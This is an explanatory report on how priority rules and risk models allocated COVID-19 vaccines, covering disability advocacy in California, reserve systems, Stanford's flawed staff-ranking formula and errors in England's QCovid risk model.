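In the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund's *Open letter to CDPH* (2021), health workers and researchers objected that the general population aged 65 to 74 would be vaccinated before people aged 45 to 64 who received state disability services. They estimated that the younger group was in more danger. They cited insurance records of COVID-19 patients under 70, in which people with intellectual or developmental disabilities had about 3.6 to 4.8 times the odds of dying after adjustment for age and gender. Many disabled people also could not isolate because they depended on care workers who visited several homes.

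The letter asked the state to include people of any age who received long-term disability services, and to add a "safety valve" for others who could provide medical evidence of high risk. Checking that evidence would have brought back some of the delay that California was trying to avoid. Including people who received disability services would have taken much less time, because the state already knew who was enrolled in its programmes. California partly conceded, and from mid-March it opened vaccination to people aged 16 to 64 with certain serious illnesses or disabilities.

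### Reserves and vulnerability indices

A reserve system sets aside part of the supply for a named group and ranks people separately within each part. This guarantees the group a minimum, and no one has to decide, for example, how many years of age a disadvantage should count for. In October 2020 the National Academies proposed a national version that would reserve 10% of the vaccine as an extra share for states with more disadvantaged residents. Johnson and Forster, working with the ethicist Harald Schmidt and three economists who design such systems, estimated that this could reach 12.3 million more vulnerable people in the early phases. Federal officials did not adopt the proposal, and even if they had, the extra doses would have reached those people only if the states had passed them on.

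Several states set up their own versions, usually with the CDC's Social Vulnerability Index. The index combines 15 census measures, including poverty and crowded housing, to identify areas that a disaster would hit hardest. Tennessee planned to reserve 10% of its doses for areas with high scores, and by February it had sent extra doses to 35 counties. One was Haywood County, which is about half Black and had a COVID-19 death rate more than double the state average.

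The size of a reserve is little guide to its effect unless officials also state the order in which they fill it. Suppose a town has 100 doses for 200 people, ranked from oldest to youngest, and every fifth person on the list lives in a vulnerable neighbourhood. The town reserves 20 doses for these residents and offers the other 80 to everyone in order of age.

If officials hand out the reserved doses first, they go to the 20 oldest vulnerable residents, whose places on the list range from 5 to 100. The open doses then go to the other 80 people in the top 100. The same 100 people would be vaccinated without a reserve.

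If officials give out the open doses first, those doses go to the top 80 people, including 16 vulnerable residents. The 20 reserved doses then go to the next 20 vulnerable residents, the last of whom ranks 180th.

| | Vulnerable residents vaccinated | Others vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 20 | 80 |
| 20 reserved doses, filled first | 20 | 80 |
| 20 reserved doses, filled last | 36 | 64 |
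| 36 reserved doses, filled first | 36 | 64 |

A town could therefore announce a 20% reserve that changes nothing because it is filled first, or fill it last and reach the same people as a 36% reserve filled first. Filling the reserve last takes doses from 16 people between places 81 and 99 in line and gives them to younger people in vulnerable neighbourhoods. This saves lives only if living in those neighbourhoods raises their risk by more than being younger lowers it.

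An area index is also an imprecise measure of a person's circumstances, because a wealthy retiree in a poor district qualifies and a poor family in a wealthy district does not. Demographers warned that the census survey can have large margins of error for the smallest areas.

Even when a state chooses vaccination sites well, those sites may not get the doses. Pennsylvania's choice of pharmacy sites for a federal programme favoured neighbourhoods with larger Black populations, but the pharmacy companies then shipped far fewer doses to those sites. *Racial disparities in Phase 1 COVID-19 vaccine shipments to Neighborhood sites* found that White residents had 81.4% more of the programme's doses shipped to their neighbourhoods than Black residents did.

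### A simulation of the competing orders

*Evaluation of Vaccination Strategies to Compare Efficient and Equitable Vaccine Allocation* (Kipnis, Soltesz and colleagues, 2021) compared orders of vaccination using the records of 3.2 million adult members of Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, an insurer and hospital system. The researchers built one risk score that used age, sex, race, existing illness, laboratory results and neighbourhood deprivation to predict who would test positive (AUROC 0.71). A second score used age, sex and existing illness to predict which infected people would need hospital care (AUROC 0.82). They split each score into low, medium and high bands, which gave nine groups, and placed the groups with the highest hospitalisation rates first in the vaccination order.

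They then simulated vaccinating 10,000 people a day from May to December 2020, when these members had 7,867 COVID-19 hospitalisations. A hospitalisation counted as avoided if it came more than a month after the patient's simulated vaccination. The team shuffled the months 250 times and averaged the results to keep them from depending on when the real waves happened.

| Order | Hospitalisations avoided | Household infections avoided | Hispanic members vaccinated in 8 months | Black members vaccinated in 8 months |
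|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,645 | 2,301 | – | – |
| CDC phases (approximation) | 4,085 | 2,793 | 95% | 74% |
| Oldest first | 4,362 | 1,722 | 68% | 75% |
| Both risk scores | 4,954 | 2,538 | 100% | 90% |

Prioritising people by both risk scores prevented the most hospitalisations. Prioritising by age alone achieved about three-quarters of that improvement over a random order, which supports California's view that a crude rule can achieve most of the benefit. The age rule did worst at preventing infections within households, worse even than a random order, because it left younger adults until last. It also left nearly a third of Hispanic members unvaccinated after eight months.

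The comparison is probably biased towards the risk scores, because the researchers fitted them to records from February to September 2020, which overlap with the test months. The ranges across the 250 runs also overlap widely. Kaiser had no reliable data on occupations, so the "essential workers" in its version of the CDC phases were working-age members with a high predicted risk of infection. No state could have identified them that way. The infection score used race, which could be unlawful in a real priority rule, and Kipnis and colleagues suggest neighbourhood deprivation as a legally safer alternative.

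The simulation assumed 10,000 vaccinations a day whatever the order, so it could not test whether using a risk score would have slowed vaccination. It would not necessarily have done so. An insurer with complete records could invite its members in order of risk, and clinic staff would only have to check the invitation. Most American states had no such records in early 2021, but England had national records and used a risk model to add people to its priority list.

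## Stanford's vaccine algorithm, December 2020

The CDC's first vaccination phase covered every health care worker, a group that *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols* (Parker, Persad and Peek, 2022) calls overly broad. The first shipments were too small for all of them, so hospitals had to rank their own staff. Stanford Medicine, an academic health system in California, used a points formula. The formula gave residents and fellows seven of the first 5,000 places. Residents are doctors in specialist training who do much of a hospital's bedside work, and fellows are training further in a subspecialty. Stanford had about 1,300 residents and fellows, and many were treating COVID-19 patients.

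### What Stanford planned

On 9 December 2020, Stanford said it would reserve its first doses for "high-risk frontline essential workers", according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to start administering COVID-19 vaccines to medical workers next week* (2020). Stanford Health Care's *COVID-19 Vaccine Media Kit* (2020) describes a planning group of experts in ethics, infection control and operations. Its principles were to keep essential health workers safe, reduce the effect of health disparities, and be fair and transparent.

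The planners were well qualified. Stanford Health Care's *With guidance from faculty experts, Stanford Medicine prepares to deploy COVID-19 vaccine* notes that Grace Lee, a member of the federal committee that recommended the national vaccination order, sat on the planning committee. The ethicist David Magnus chaired the subcommittee on priorities. A week before the first injections, he explained in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers tackle vaccine distribution’s ethical, operational challenges* (2020) that emphasizing different values leads to different allocations. But according to Angela Primbas, a resident in internal medicine, the planners did not involve residents, senior doctors, training directors or department chairs.

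Stanford also said that its plan strictly followed federal and state directives. The California Department of Public Health's *Guidelines to Californias Health Departments Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccine During Phase 1A* (2020) recommended ranking workers by type of facility or role, then by the facility's location, and only then by personal attributes. Among those attributes, the risk of exposure at work was the "primary criterion", ahead of age, existing illness and race. The guidelines also specified that exposure outside work should not count.

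The state had therefore recommended considering exposure before age, and using age only to separate workers with similar exposure. Stanford instead added points together, so enough points for age could outweigh any difference in exposure.

### How the score worked

The formula gave each employee a "Vaccination Sequence Score" between 0 and 3.48, and people with higher scores had priority. MIT Technology Review published a slide showing the formula, and Stanford confirmed to the student newspaper that the slide was genuine.

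| Part of the score | What it used |
|---|---|
| Employee | Age, with points for being 65 and over or 25 and under |
| Job | COVID-19 prevalence by role and department |
| Job | Percentage positive for COVID-19 by role and department |
| Job | The role's share of all COVID-19 tests collected at Stanford |
| State guidance | California Department of Public Health guidelines |

Stanford's staff wrote the algorithm's rules by hand, though the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving AI, lists the technique as machine learning. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) and a San Francisco Chronicle report, which Government Technology reprinted as *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*, describe the slide but don't give the number of points each input was worth. Stanford declined to discuss the formula with the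 Chronicle.

The job inputs have weaknesses however they are weighted. BigDATAwire found the first two "oddly similar", and if they measure nearly the same thing, the formula counted it twice. The third input rises with the number of people who do a job. Suppose 4,000 nurses take one test each and 100 respiratory therapists take ten each. The nurses would score four times as high, with 4,000 tests to the therapists' 1,000, although each therapist is tested ten times as often.

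None of the inputs recorded whether a person was currently treating COVID-19 patients, so a doctor who had worked from home since March could still be scored using the figures for a busy department. Mary Leonard, who chaired the pediatrics department, said the formula also favoured people at the greatest risk of catching the virus outside the hospital. The state had said not to count that kind of exposure.

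### Why only seven residents made the list

A chief resident emailed colleagues one explanation that leaders had given. Palo Alto Online (2020) reports that, according to this email, residents received no points for "location" because they rotate and have no fixed place of work, such as a nursing unit. They also received fewer points because they were young. Most residents are in their late twenties or early thirties, too old for the bonus at 25 and too young for the one at 65.

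In *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (The Stanford Daily, 2020), Leonard cited age and the cut-off as the explanation. Most residents and fellows were within the first 10,000 places, she wrote, but only 5,000 doses were available. Leaders had not realised that "essentially none would fall in the first wave".

If Leonard was right, more than 640 residents and fellows ranked between 5,001 and 10,000, compared with seven in the first 5,000. They probably bunched together because they had similar ages, similar jobs and no department, which left the formula little information to separate them. When a large group has nearly identical scores, a small change in supply can include or exclude almost all of it, so anyone who checked the list with a cutoff of 10,000 would have seen nothing wrong.

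The important check was to count the residents among the first 5,000 names. Stanford put its workforce at more than 35,000, so a random draw of 5,000 names would have included up to about 186 residents and fellows. The formula was meant to favour frontline staff, but it selected far fewer residents and fellows than a random draw would have.

Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist and AI researcher at Harvard, suggested a test that did not need the full list. He said the developers could have emailed staff and asked them to enter their job, age and level of training (Ross and Brodwin, 2020, *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*). The replies would quickly have shown what the allocation looked like. Beam thought the developers might have skipped testing because the rules were simple enough to understand and they assumed the results would be what they intended.

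### A worked example

Whitney Robinson, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, compared a 68-year-old radiologist at Stanford with a 29-year-old resident who worked in the emergency department every day. The table uses a similar pair, a 68-year-old doctor who works from home and a 29-year-old resident in intensive care. Its weights are all invented. Staff get 1 point if they are 65 and over or 25 and under, up to 1 point for the level of COVID-19 in the department recorded for them, and 1 point under state guidance, which covers everyone on the hospital's staff.

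| | Doctor, 68, at home | Resident, 29, in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 0 |
| Recorded department | 0.6 | 0 (none recorded) |
| State guidance | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **2.6** | **1.0** |
| Total if the resident's unit is recorded (0.9) | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Total if the doctor is also recorded as remote (0) | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Total if both records are right and department is worth up to 3 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
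| Total if department is worth up to 3 but neither record is corrected | 3.8 | 1.0 |

With these weights, correcting the records almost closes the gap, but the resident still ranks lower because age counts for too much. If the age bonus were 0.5, correcting both records would put the resident first.

The last row shows that giving exposure more weight can backfire. Tripling the points for department without correcting the records would widen the doctor's lead from 1.6 points to 2.8, because the extra points go to people whose department is on file.

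A sequence like the state's would have avoided the trade-off between age and exposure. With correct records, the resident in intensive care would have gone ahead of the doctor working from home, whatever their ages, because the resident was more exposed. But if the records left out the resident's department, the resident could still have ended up behind the doctor.

### From 15 to 18 December

The Chief Resident Council, which represents the residents, later wrote that leaders had identified an error in the algorithm on Tuesday 15 December and decided not to revise the plan. On Wednesday Stanford said in a press release that it was ready to vaccinate. It expected 3,900 doses for its main hospital system and 975 for its affiliate ValleyCare. Together these make up most of the 5,000 doses mentioned in news reports.

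The doses arrived on Thursday 17 December, and staff learned who was on the list. Stanford had asked residents that week to volunteer for extra shifts in intensive care, according to ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020). The people who ran the residents' training were also surprised. They told pediatrics residents in an email that they "had been told that residents and fellows would be in the first wave", according to The Washington Post's *Stanford apologizes for coronavirus vaccine plan that left out many front-line doctors* (2020). The Association of American Medical Colleges had advised academic hospitals to consider residents who cared directly for patients as essential workers.

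In a letter sent that day, the council said the list included senior faculty who had worked from home since March and had no patients to see in person. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, replied with an apology for "several unintended missteps" and said that a coming shipment of the Moderna vaccine made him increasingly confident of vaccinating everyone. He did not promise to change the next day's list.

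On Friday 18 December, residents and fellows protested where the hospital had invited journalists to photograph the first injections. The Los Angeles Times' *Stanford ‘neglecting its front-line workers’ in COVID-19 vaccine rollout, doctors say* (2020) put the crowd at a few dozen, while The Stanford Daily put it at more than 200. One protester carried a sign saying they had seen 16 COVID-19 patients in 24 hours, more than double the number of residents getting the vaccine. Tim Morrison, a director of ambulatory care, told the crowd that the algorithm "clearly didn't work", but the protesters were not satisfied, and one shouted, "Algorithms suck!"

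Stanford's leaders emailed all staff later that day, accepting complete responsibility. They admitted that they "should have acted more swiftly to address the errors", according to Michigan Public's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents*. They also conceded "significant gaps" in the plan, according to SorryWatch, a blog about public apologies. The blog objected that the email didn't specify the gaps or their causes.

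### What leaders knew on Tuesday

Sehgal's account of the mistake differs from the residents'. He told The Stanford Daily that the first lists "were intended for review and they became published and interpreted as final", and that leaders began correcting course on Thursday morning. He declined to say whether leaders had known of an error in the algorithm before the lists went out.

Both accounts could be true. Leaders might have noticed a problem on Tuesday, expected a review to fix it, and then lost control of the lists. The council called its claim about Tuesday "our understanding" and gave no source. But the claim fits the leaders' admission that they should have acted more swiftly, and Sehgal did not deny it. Residents also said the vaccine task force left the list unchanged when they contacted it.

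Sehgal's suggestion that the lists were drafts is also hard to reconcile with the timetable. The lists came out on Thursday and vaccination began on Friday, so department heads had less than a day to review thousands of names and have any errors corrected.

### The replacement

Some fixes began before Stanford had a new plan. Mary Hawn, who chaired the surgery department, asked colleagues on the list to "bring a resident that is patient facing" to be vaccinated in their place. Laurence Katznelson, an associate dean, told protesters that department chairs would ask faculty without other illnesses to give up their slots. For the rest of Friday, vaccination was largely first come, first served. Andrea Henkel, a resident, queued for 90 minutes in the hospital atrium and got a dose. Queues are a poor way to reach frontline staff because people on shift in intensive care cannot leave to join them.

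By the night of Monday 21 December, Stanford had vaccinated more than 600 residents and fellows and nearly 4,000 patient-facing workers in total. The new method, which The Stanford Daily described on 24 December, sorted workplaces into three levels of exposure:

- emergency departments, intensive care and COVID-19 units
- lower-risk areas of the hospital
- outpatient clinics and remote work

Age and existing illness still counted, but exposure now carried more weight. Departments rather than the formula decided who was eligible first. Spencer Craven, a fellow in neurocritical care, said that leaders had simply emailed department heads to ask who was at the highest risk. A department head knows which residents are working in intensive care each week, which the central records apparently did not show, but heads can also have favourites.

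Stanford set up a Vaccine Governance Committee to oversee the plan and a public dashboard to report its progress daily. Both were still operating the following spring, according to Stanford Medicine's *FAQs* (2021), an internal guide for staff. The Chief Resident Council was also to have representatives on hospital committees.

In May 2022 the residents voted 835 to 214 to join a union, according to the federal labour board's record (NLRB, *Stanford Health Care*, 2022). The union dates its campaign to the vaccine protest (CIR-SEIU, *Frontline Stanford Doctors Overwhelmingly Win Union Vote*).

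The medical harm was probably small, since hundreds of residents waited only a few days longer than they should have. The error came to light quickly because the people it affected worked in the same building as the people who benefited. They could share what they knew, including who had been working from home. Patients seldom know who else is on the list when a hospital ranks them for a drug or a ventilator.

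### What other hospitals did

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) put everyone who worked in its COVID-19 units, emergency rooms and other high-risk areas in one priority group, whatever their job. A lottery then chose who got the first appointments. Like Stanford, UCSF wanted to protect workers from neighbourhoods with many infections, including the heavily Latino Mission District. It did not award points for where workers lived, because many workers from these neighbourhoods, such as janitors who cleaned high-risk areas, were already in the priority group.

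Of UCSF's first 896 vaccine recipients, just over half were nurses and residents. Technicians, respiratory therapists and other health workers made up about 19%, and faculty from emergency and intensive care made up 17.5%. The other 8% included drivers and cleaners. These figures would be more informative with the size of each group, but Stanford needed this kind of count before releasing its list.

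A lottery within an exposure group also protects against the bunching that hurt Stanford's residents. If residents make up a fifth of the group, they can expect about a fifth of the doses, however many arrive. The hospital still has to know who works where, and a lottery ignores differences in risk within the group.

Kaiser Permanente, which vaccinated staff at 21 medical centres in the region, never considered using an algorithm. Stephen Parodi, who led its COVID-19 response, said the decision needed clinical and operational experts and "can't be delegated to anyone but our experts". But experts also designed Stanford's formula. Kaiser gave priority to employees with the most patient contact, which is also an allocation rule, though it doesn't use points. The difference from Stanford that mattered was probably that Kaiser and UCSF both began with exposure at work.

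Hospitals could rank staff in much more detail and still put exposure first. The academic hospital in *Factors Associated With COVID-19 Vaccine Receipt by Health Care Personnel* considered how likely staff were to be exposed to airborne particles during care, how often they worked near patients' mouths and airways, and how long they spent with patients. It offered the vaccine in five waves between 16 December and 7 January. Karen Hao, who reported on the Stanford case for MIT Technology Review, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that many of the hospitals she contacted used simpler rules, usually considering only a person's department.

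### Objective, data or release

Obermeyer, who had studied the spending algorithm in 2019, reviewed Stanford's slide for the Chronicle and blamed the formula's objective. The formula seemed to put too much weight on who would become seriously ill if infected, and too little on who was likely to be infected. He thought both algorithms had been designed to answer the wrong question, and he objected to leaders using "an error in the algorithm" as an excuse when they had designed the algorithm themselves.

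Preventing deaths among staff is a reasonable aim, though, and it can favour the doctor at home. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 doctors like the one in the example each have a 1% chance of infection over the next month and a 1% chance of dying if infected. On average, one would die. If 10,000 residents each have a 20% chance of infection and a 0.02% chance of dying if infected, an average of 0.4 would die. Vaccinating the doctors would prevent more deaths, but vaccinating the residents would prevent 20 times as many infections and keep far more staff at work. Sehgal, defending Stanford, made the related point that a formula that gives more weight to severe illness will rank younger staff lower, while one that gives more weight to direct patient care hinders "other equity goals".

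However, Stanford had already chosen between these aims. It had promised the first doses to frontline workers and said it was following state guidance that put exposure at work first. The formula was flawed because it did not carry out that choice.

Beam attributed the problem to a mismatch between the people the planners had in mind and the people they ranked. Older people are at greater risk in general, but many of Stanford's older doctors were not treating COVID-19 patients. If the chief resident's email was accurate, the missing locations made the mismatch worse, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. One resident, speaking anonymously, told the Los Angeles Times that the list had also passed over some fully qualified doctors in intensive care and infectious diseases, who would normally have had a department on record. This is only a single account, but it suggests that the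 weights were wrong as well as the data.

Hao emphasised that no residents had helped to design the rule and that staff had no way to report problems once it was in use. Two University of Chicago doctors, writing in The Stanford Daily (*Prioritizing transparency and accountability in health care worker COVID-19 vaccination*, 2021), similarly blamed the lack of a "sanity check" and suggested that involving frontline workers might have prevented the error.

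The release process was the most serious of the three failures. A first attempt at a formula will often contain a bad weight or a missing field, and planners under pressure cannot expect to find every fault by reading the rules. Counting the residents in the first 5,000 would have taken minutes and exposed the problem, whether it came from the weights or the records. Staff apparently did review the results, "multiple times" according to a neurology resident who helped plan the protest, but human review was not enough without someone checking how many people in each group had been selected.

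The count also has to include groups with less influence than doctors. The residents' letter brought up nurses, therapists and janitors, but news reports gave a precise figure only for residents and fellows. It remains unclear how many of Stanford's janitors were in the original 5,000.

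## England's QCovid risk model and errors in patient records, 2020 to 2021

Researchers led by the University of Oxford estimated the weights in England's QCovid risk model from the records of six million adults, whereas Stanford's planners chose the weights in their vaccine formula themselves. In February 2021 the health service ran QCovid on national records and added about 1.7 million people to its list of those at highest risk from COVID-19. About 820,000 of them moved up the queue for a vaccine. The model did well in large tests, but the records officials fed into it had gaps and mistakes, which patients and doctors began finding within days.

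### How researchers built the model

England started its Shielded Patient List in March 2020, and the government advised people on it to shield by staying at home and avoiding face-to-face contact. Officials and doctors put about 2.2 million people on the list, mostly for single conditions such as an organ transplant or severe asthma. This approach missed people with several moderate risks that were dangerous in combination, so the Chief Medical Officer for England asked an expert group whether a statistical model could find them.

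Clift, Coupland and colleagues built and tested QCovid using the records of 1,205 general practices, linked to hospital records, COVID-19 tests and death certificates (*Living risk prediction algorithm (QCOVID) for risk of hospital admission and mortality*, 2020). They built the model on 6.08 million adults from three-quarters of the practices and tested it on 2.17 million from the rest. Among the 6.08 million, 4,384 people died of COVID-19 in the 97 days to 30 April 2020.

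*Common protocol for validation of the QCOVID algorithm* lists 40 inputs to the model, 33 of them medical conditions or treatments. The rest include age, sex, ethnicity, body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) and neighbourhood deprivation. The researchers fitted separate equations for men and women. They let the effect of type 2 diabetes vary with age because diabetes raised risk by a larger multiple in younger adults. They left out pregnancy because too few pregnant women had died to estimate its effect.

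QCovid predicts the chance that a person will both catch the virus and die of it. Estimating the risk of death once infected would have required widespread testing, and in spring 2020 England mostly tested people ill enough to go to hospital. The predictions therefore depend on how people behaved that spring. Patients already on the shielding list had largely stayed at home, which made them look safer than they were. *Shielding* (Hazell, Leach and Dhillon, 2021), a training module for general practitioners (GPs), told doctors not to remove these patients from the list on the basis of a low QCovid score.

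### How accurate it was

Clift and colleagues report a C statistic (a version of AUROC for the time until an event) of 0.928 for men and 0.933 for women. The 5% of people with the highest predicted risk accounted for 75.7% of the deaths. The model was well calibrated for the first wave, though it slightly underestimated the highest risks. In May and June, its estimates for people at high risk of death were less accurate until the team adjusted them.

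The Office for National Statistics then tested the equations on 34.9 million adults. *An external validation of the QCovid risk prediction algorithm* (Nafilyan, Humberstone and colleagues, 2021) reported C statistics of 0.935 for men and 0.945 for women. About 14% of these adults had probably also been in the data used to build the model, but the results were similar in GP practices that used a different computer system and had contributed no data to the model.

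These figures are not directly comparable with SOFA's much lower 0.77, because the tasks are different. SOFA is used to rank patients who are all in intensive care, while much of QCovid's score could come from ranking 85-year-olds as higher risk than 25-year-olds. Within single age bands, QCovid's C statistic was lower but still above 0.7 in each.

Even a very good ranking selects many people who would have survived. The top 2% in Clift and colleagues' test group contained 43,461 people, of whom 971, or about 1 in 45, died in the 97 days.

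### Who set the threshold

The researchers did not set a cut-off, and wrote that it should depend on the purpose, the available resources and the ethical framework. The Chief Medical Officer chose it in consultation with senior clinicians, according to *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment*, an account by NHS Digital, the health service's data body. People were added to the list if their absolute risk was at least 0.5%, or 1 in 200, or if their relative risk was at least 10, meaning at least 10 times the risk of someone of the same age and sex with no other risk factors.

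The absolute test mostly identifies older people, while the relative test identifies younger people whose risk is much higher than that of others their age, even if few of them will die. The table shows three examples, one from Clift and colleagues and two from GP Contract's *What I know so far about QCovid, Shielding and Gestational Diabetes* (2021), a blog post by a GP in Swindon.

| Person | Absolute risk | Relative risk | Added to the list? |
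|---|---|---|---|
| Black African man, 55, type 2 diabetes, BMI 27.7 | 1 in 913 | 10.8 | Yes |
| White woman, 35, type 2 diabetes, BMI 31 | 1 in 9,709 | 17 | Yes |
| The same woman without diabetes | About 1 in 97,000 | 1.7 | No |

Neither of the people who qualified had a risk close to 1 in 200. In Clift and colleagues' test data, the top 5% by relative risk accounted for only 51% of deaths, so relative risk is the weaker guide to who will die. It still helped in a vaccine queue already ordered largely by age, because it brought forward people whom an age rule would have left until late.

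NHS England's *Information on an additional cohort of patients identified at increased risk* (2021), a letter to doctors dated 16 February, said that newly listed people under 65 would go to the top of cohort 6, the sixth group in the national vaccination order, and that those aged 70 and over should already have been offered a vaccine. NHS Digital added people to the list without asking their doctors first, and by the end of the month it had grown to 3.8 million people.

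### How a missing field raised a score

Some records lacked a person's weight, ethnicity, sex or postcode. NHS Digital filled each gap with a default value, taking what it called a precautionary approach by preferring to overestimate risk. If ethnicity was missing, it used the group with the highest risk, which was Black African according to Hazell and colleagues. It counted people of unknown sex as male and gave those without a recorded BMI a BMI of 31, which is in the obese range. If a postcode was missing, it assumed average deprivation.

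If a 55-year-old White man otherwise matched the first person in the table, but his practice had never recorded his ethnicity, the national run would have scored him as Black African. This would have given him a relative risk of 10.8 and put him on the list. If the model's estimate for a Black African man were 1.5 times its estimate for an otherwise identical White man (an invented figure), his relative risk should have been 7.2, and he should not have been listed. Any difference between the two estimates above about 8% would have been enough to list him wrongly.

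The default BMI of 31 was higher than that of most people with a recorded BMI in Clift and colleagues' data, about three-quarters of whom were below 30. NHS Digital described 31 as the midpoint of its population data. It is also exactly halfway between 15 and 47, the lowest and highest values the run allowed. A missing BMI was, if anything, a mild sign of low risk, since people without a recorded BMI made up 15% of the people in Clift and colleagues' data but only 8% of the deaths, perhaps because younger and healthier people see their doctor less.

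The GP magazine Pulse reported in *Over 400,000 patients given inflated Covid risk scores due to missing data* that about 430,000 patients had at least one default value in place of missing data. NHS Digital replied that a single default was "highly unlikely" to put someone on the list by itself. That is probably right for most people, because a default changes the outcome only for someone already near the threshold.

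Neither of the large accuracy tests covered NHS Digital's use of default values for missing data. Clift and colleagues filled gaps with values that were plausible given the rest of the person's record. Nafilyan and colleagues estimated BMI in a similar way for the 44% of their sample who lacked it, and took ethnicity from the census. Both teams tested the equations, so their results are only weak evidence of how accurate NHS Digital's list was.

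The researchers also applied this precaution unevenly. A missing weight could raise someone's score, but if a record did not mention a disease, the researchers assumed the patient did not have it, so a missing diagnosis lowered the score.

### Past pregnancy diabetes read as current illness

QCovid had inputs for type 1 and type 2 diabetes but not for gestational diabetes, which is high blood sugar that develops in pregnancy and often goes away after the birth. To run the model nationally, NHS Digital drew up a longer list of medical codes than the researchers had used, according to its *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment* (2021), an entry in the health service's data dictionary. The list's type 2 category included gestational diabetes, so the model scored some healthy women who had once had it as diabetic.

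In the table, ticking the diabetes box raised the 35-year-old woman's relative risk tenfold, from well below the threshold to well above it. The GP who worked through the example noted that nearly 10,000 women like her would have to shield perfectly to prevent one death.

Women who had received letters started calling their doctors. Pulse's *History of gestational diabetes prompting patients to shield under new algorithm* quotes Gavin Jamie, a GP in Swindon, who found that roughly 20% of his practice's new shielding patients had been added because of gestational diabetes. At a large practice in York, about 100 of almost 500 new shielding patients had either gestational diabetes or no obvious reason to be on the list.

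NHS Digital first told Pulse that including these women was correct and that the University of Oxford had confirmed it. Two days later, on Sunday 21 February, NHS Digital conceded that the run might have identified some women as having diabetes when they had only had gestational diabetes, Pulse reported. By 5 March it had issued criteria for removing them from the list, according to The Diabetes Times' *Women with historical gestational diabetes records to be removed from COVID risk* (2021).

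Outsiders could work out what had gone wrong because the researchers had published the model. The Swindon GP checked the paper's list of inputs, saw that gestational diabetes was not on it, and ran an example through the online calculator. Stanford's residents, by contrast, had only a slide that did not show the weights. But publishing the equations did not prevent the error, which came from the step that translated medical codes into the model's inputs.

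The older list was a simple list of conditions, but errors in patient records affected it too. Pulse's *GPs asked to review Downs patients amid new shielding coding error* reports that some practices had coded women carrying a fetus with Down's syndrome as having the condition themselves, which put the women on the list as extremely vulnerable. NHS Digital knew of the problem and did not run QCovid on people with that code.

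### What patients and doctors could do

Shielding was voluntary, and a GP or hospital specialist could add patients to the list or remove them at any time. GPs could see whether a patient's score used a default value, and could enter better information into the clinicians' version of the model. They could also look up patients whose scores fell below the threshold. NHS Digital did not overrule doctors who had already taken someone off the list or judged them to be at low or moderate risk.

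This gave patients more recourse than people denied a ventilator in Massachusetts would have had, but it all went through GPs, who were also running much of the vaccination programme. Lucy Martin, a GP in Dudley, told Pulse that reviewing patients had taken her practice many hours and still left some cases unresolved.

A woman who had had gestational diabetes could come off the list on request if she had no other significant illness, her BMI was between 16 and 41, and a blood test taken since the birth and within the past year showed no diabetes. Without such a test, she stayed on the list. Hazell and colleagues note that many areas had paused routine blood tests because of the pandemic, so some women could not quickly get one.

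The government's later account of these errors is incomplete. The Department of Health and Social Care and NHS Digital's *QCovid algorithm* (2022), a transparency record that mainly covers the clinicians' version, gives "poor quality of coding" as a possible cause of wrongly listing someone. It also says that the hazardous scenarios it describes had not occurred, because staff had taken steps to prevent them. This claim is hard to reconcile with what NHS Digital admitted about gestational diabetes in February 2021.

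### The man recorded as 6.2 centimetres tall

Liam Thorp, political editor of the Liverpool Echo, was surprised to be invited early for a vaccine. He rang his GP and learned that he was in cohort 6 because of his weight, according to HoldtheFrontPage's *Journalist invited for vaccine because NHS thought he was six centimetres tall*. His practice had recorded his height as 6.2 centimetres, presumably meaning 6 feet 2 inches. A man 6.2 centimetres tall who weighed 100 kilograms would have a BMI of about 26,000.

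The mistake in Thorp's record was a typing error and had nothing to do with QCovid. A check for impossible values would have caught it. When NHS Digital ran the model, it replaced any BMI above 47 with 47, even though it thought such values were probably mistakes, so it would have scored a man with Thorp's record as severely obese. A check for impossible values would not help with gestational diabetes, because a diagnosis of diabetes in a 35-year-old woman is plausible.

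### Why officials accepted over-inclusion

Jenny Harries, the deputy chief medical officer, called the approach "risk averse", according to HuffPost's *New Shielding List*. Someone wrongly left off the list might die waiting for a vaccine, while someone wrongly added got one early, along with some alarming advice they could ignore. If officials regarded wrongly leaving someone off as 50 times as bad as wrongly adding someone, they should list anyone with more than a 1 in 51 chance, about 2%, of truly being at high risk, and expect that most people on the list would not need to be there.

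Over-inclusion still did harm, because each early dose put someone else slightly further back in the queue, and the letters frightened people and took up GPs' time. But underestimates of risk would probably have gone uncorrected, despite a reader's argument in a comment on Pulse's report that they could have been corrected and would have caused no distress. A man whose heart disease was missing from his record would have received no letter like the ones that led the healthy women to complain, so neither he nor his GP would have had any reason to ring NHS Digital. The errors that came to light are therefore a biased sample, and nobody can tell from the complaints how many people the run missed.

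Officials could have reduced the harm by setting a lower risk threshold for early vaccination than for shielding. NHS England's letter said that adding people to the shielding list was the easiest way to get them vaccinated sooner, so everyone who qualified for an early dose was also advised to shield. The Swindon GP thought an early vaccine was reasonable for women with past gestational diabetes but found the case for shielding much weaker.

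With ventilators, the harm from wrongly including a patient is closer to the harm from wrongly excluding one. If a hospital has one machine and two patients who will die without it, wrongly including one means wrongly excluding the other. Vaccine supplies kept arriving, so a person who lost a place in the queue usually just waited longer, but a patient refused a ventilator may die before another is free. A GP can also take a name off a list weeks later, whereas correcting a ventilator decision means taking the machine away from someone who is using it.

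No default value for a missing field is safe for every patient. A high score moved people forward in England's vaccine queue, but in most ventilator protocols it moves them back. Suppose one patient has a complete set of tests and a SOFA score of 6, and another scores 5 because a missing liver test was counted as normal. The second patient gets the ventilator, although the test would have added 2 points and raised the score to 7. If the hospital instead assumed the worst result for every missing test, it would turn away patients because nobody had had time to draw their blood.

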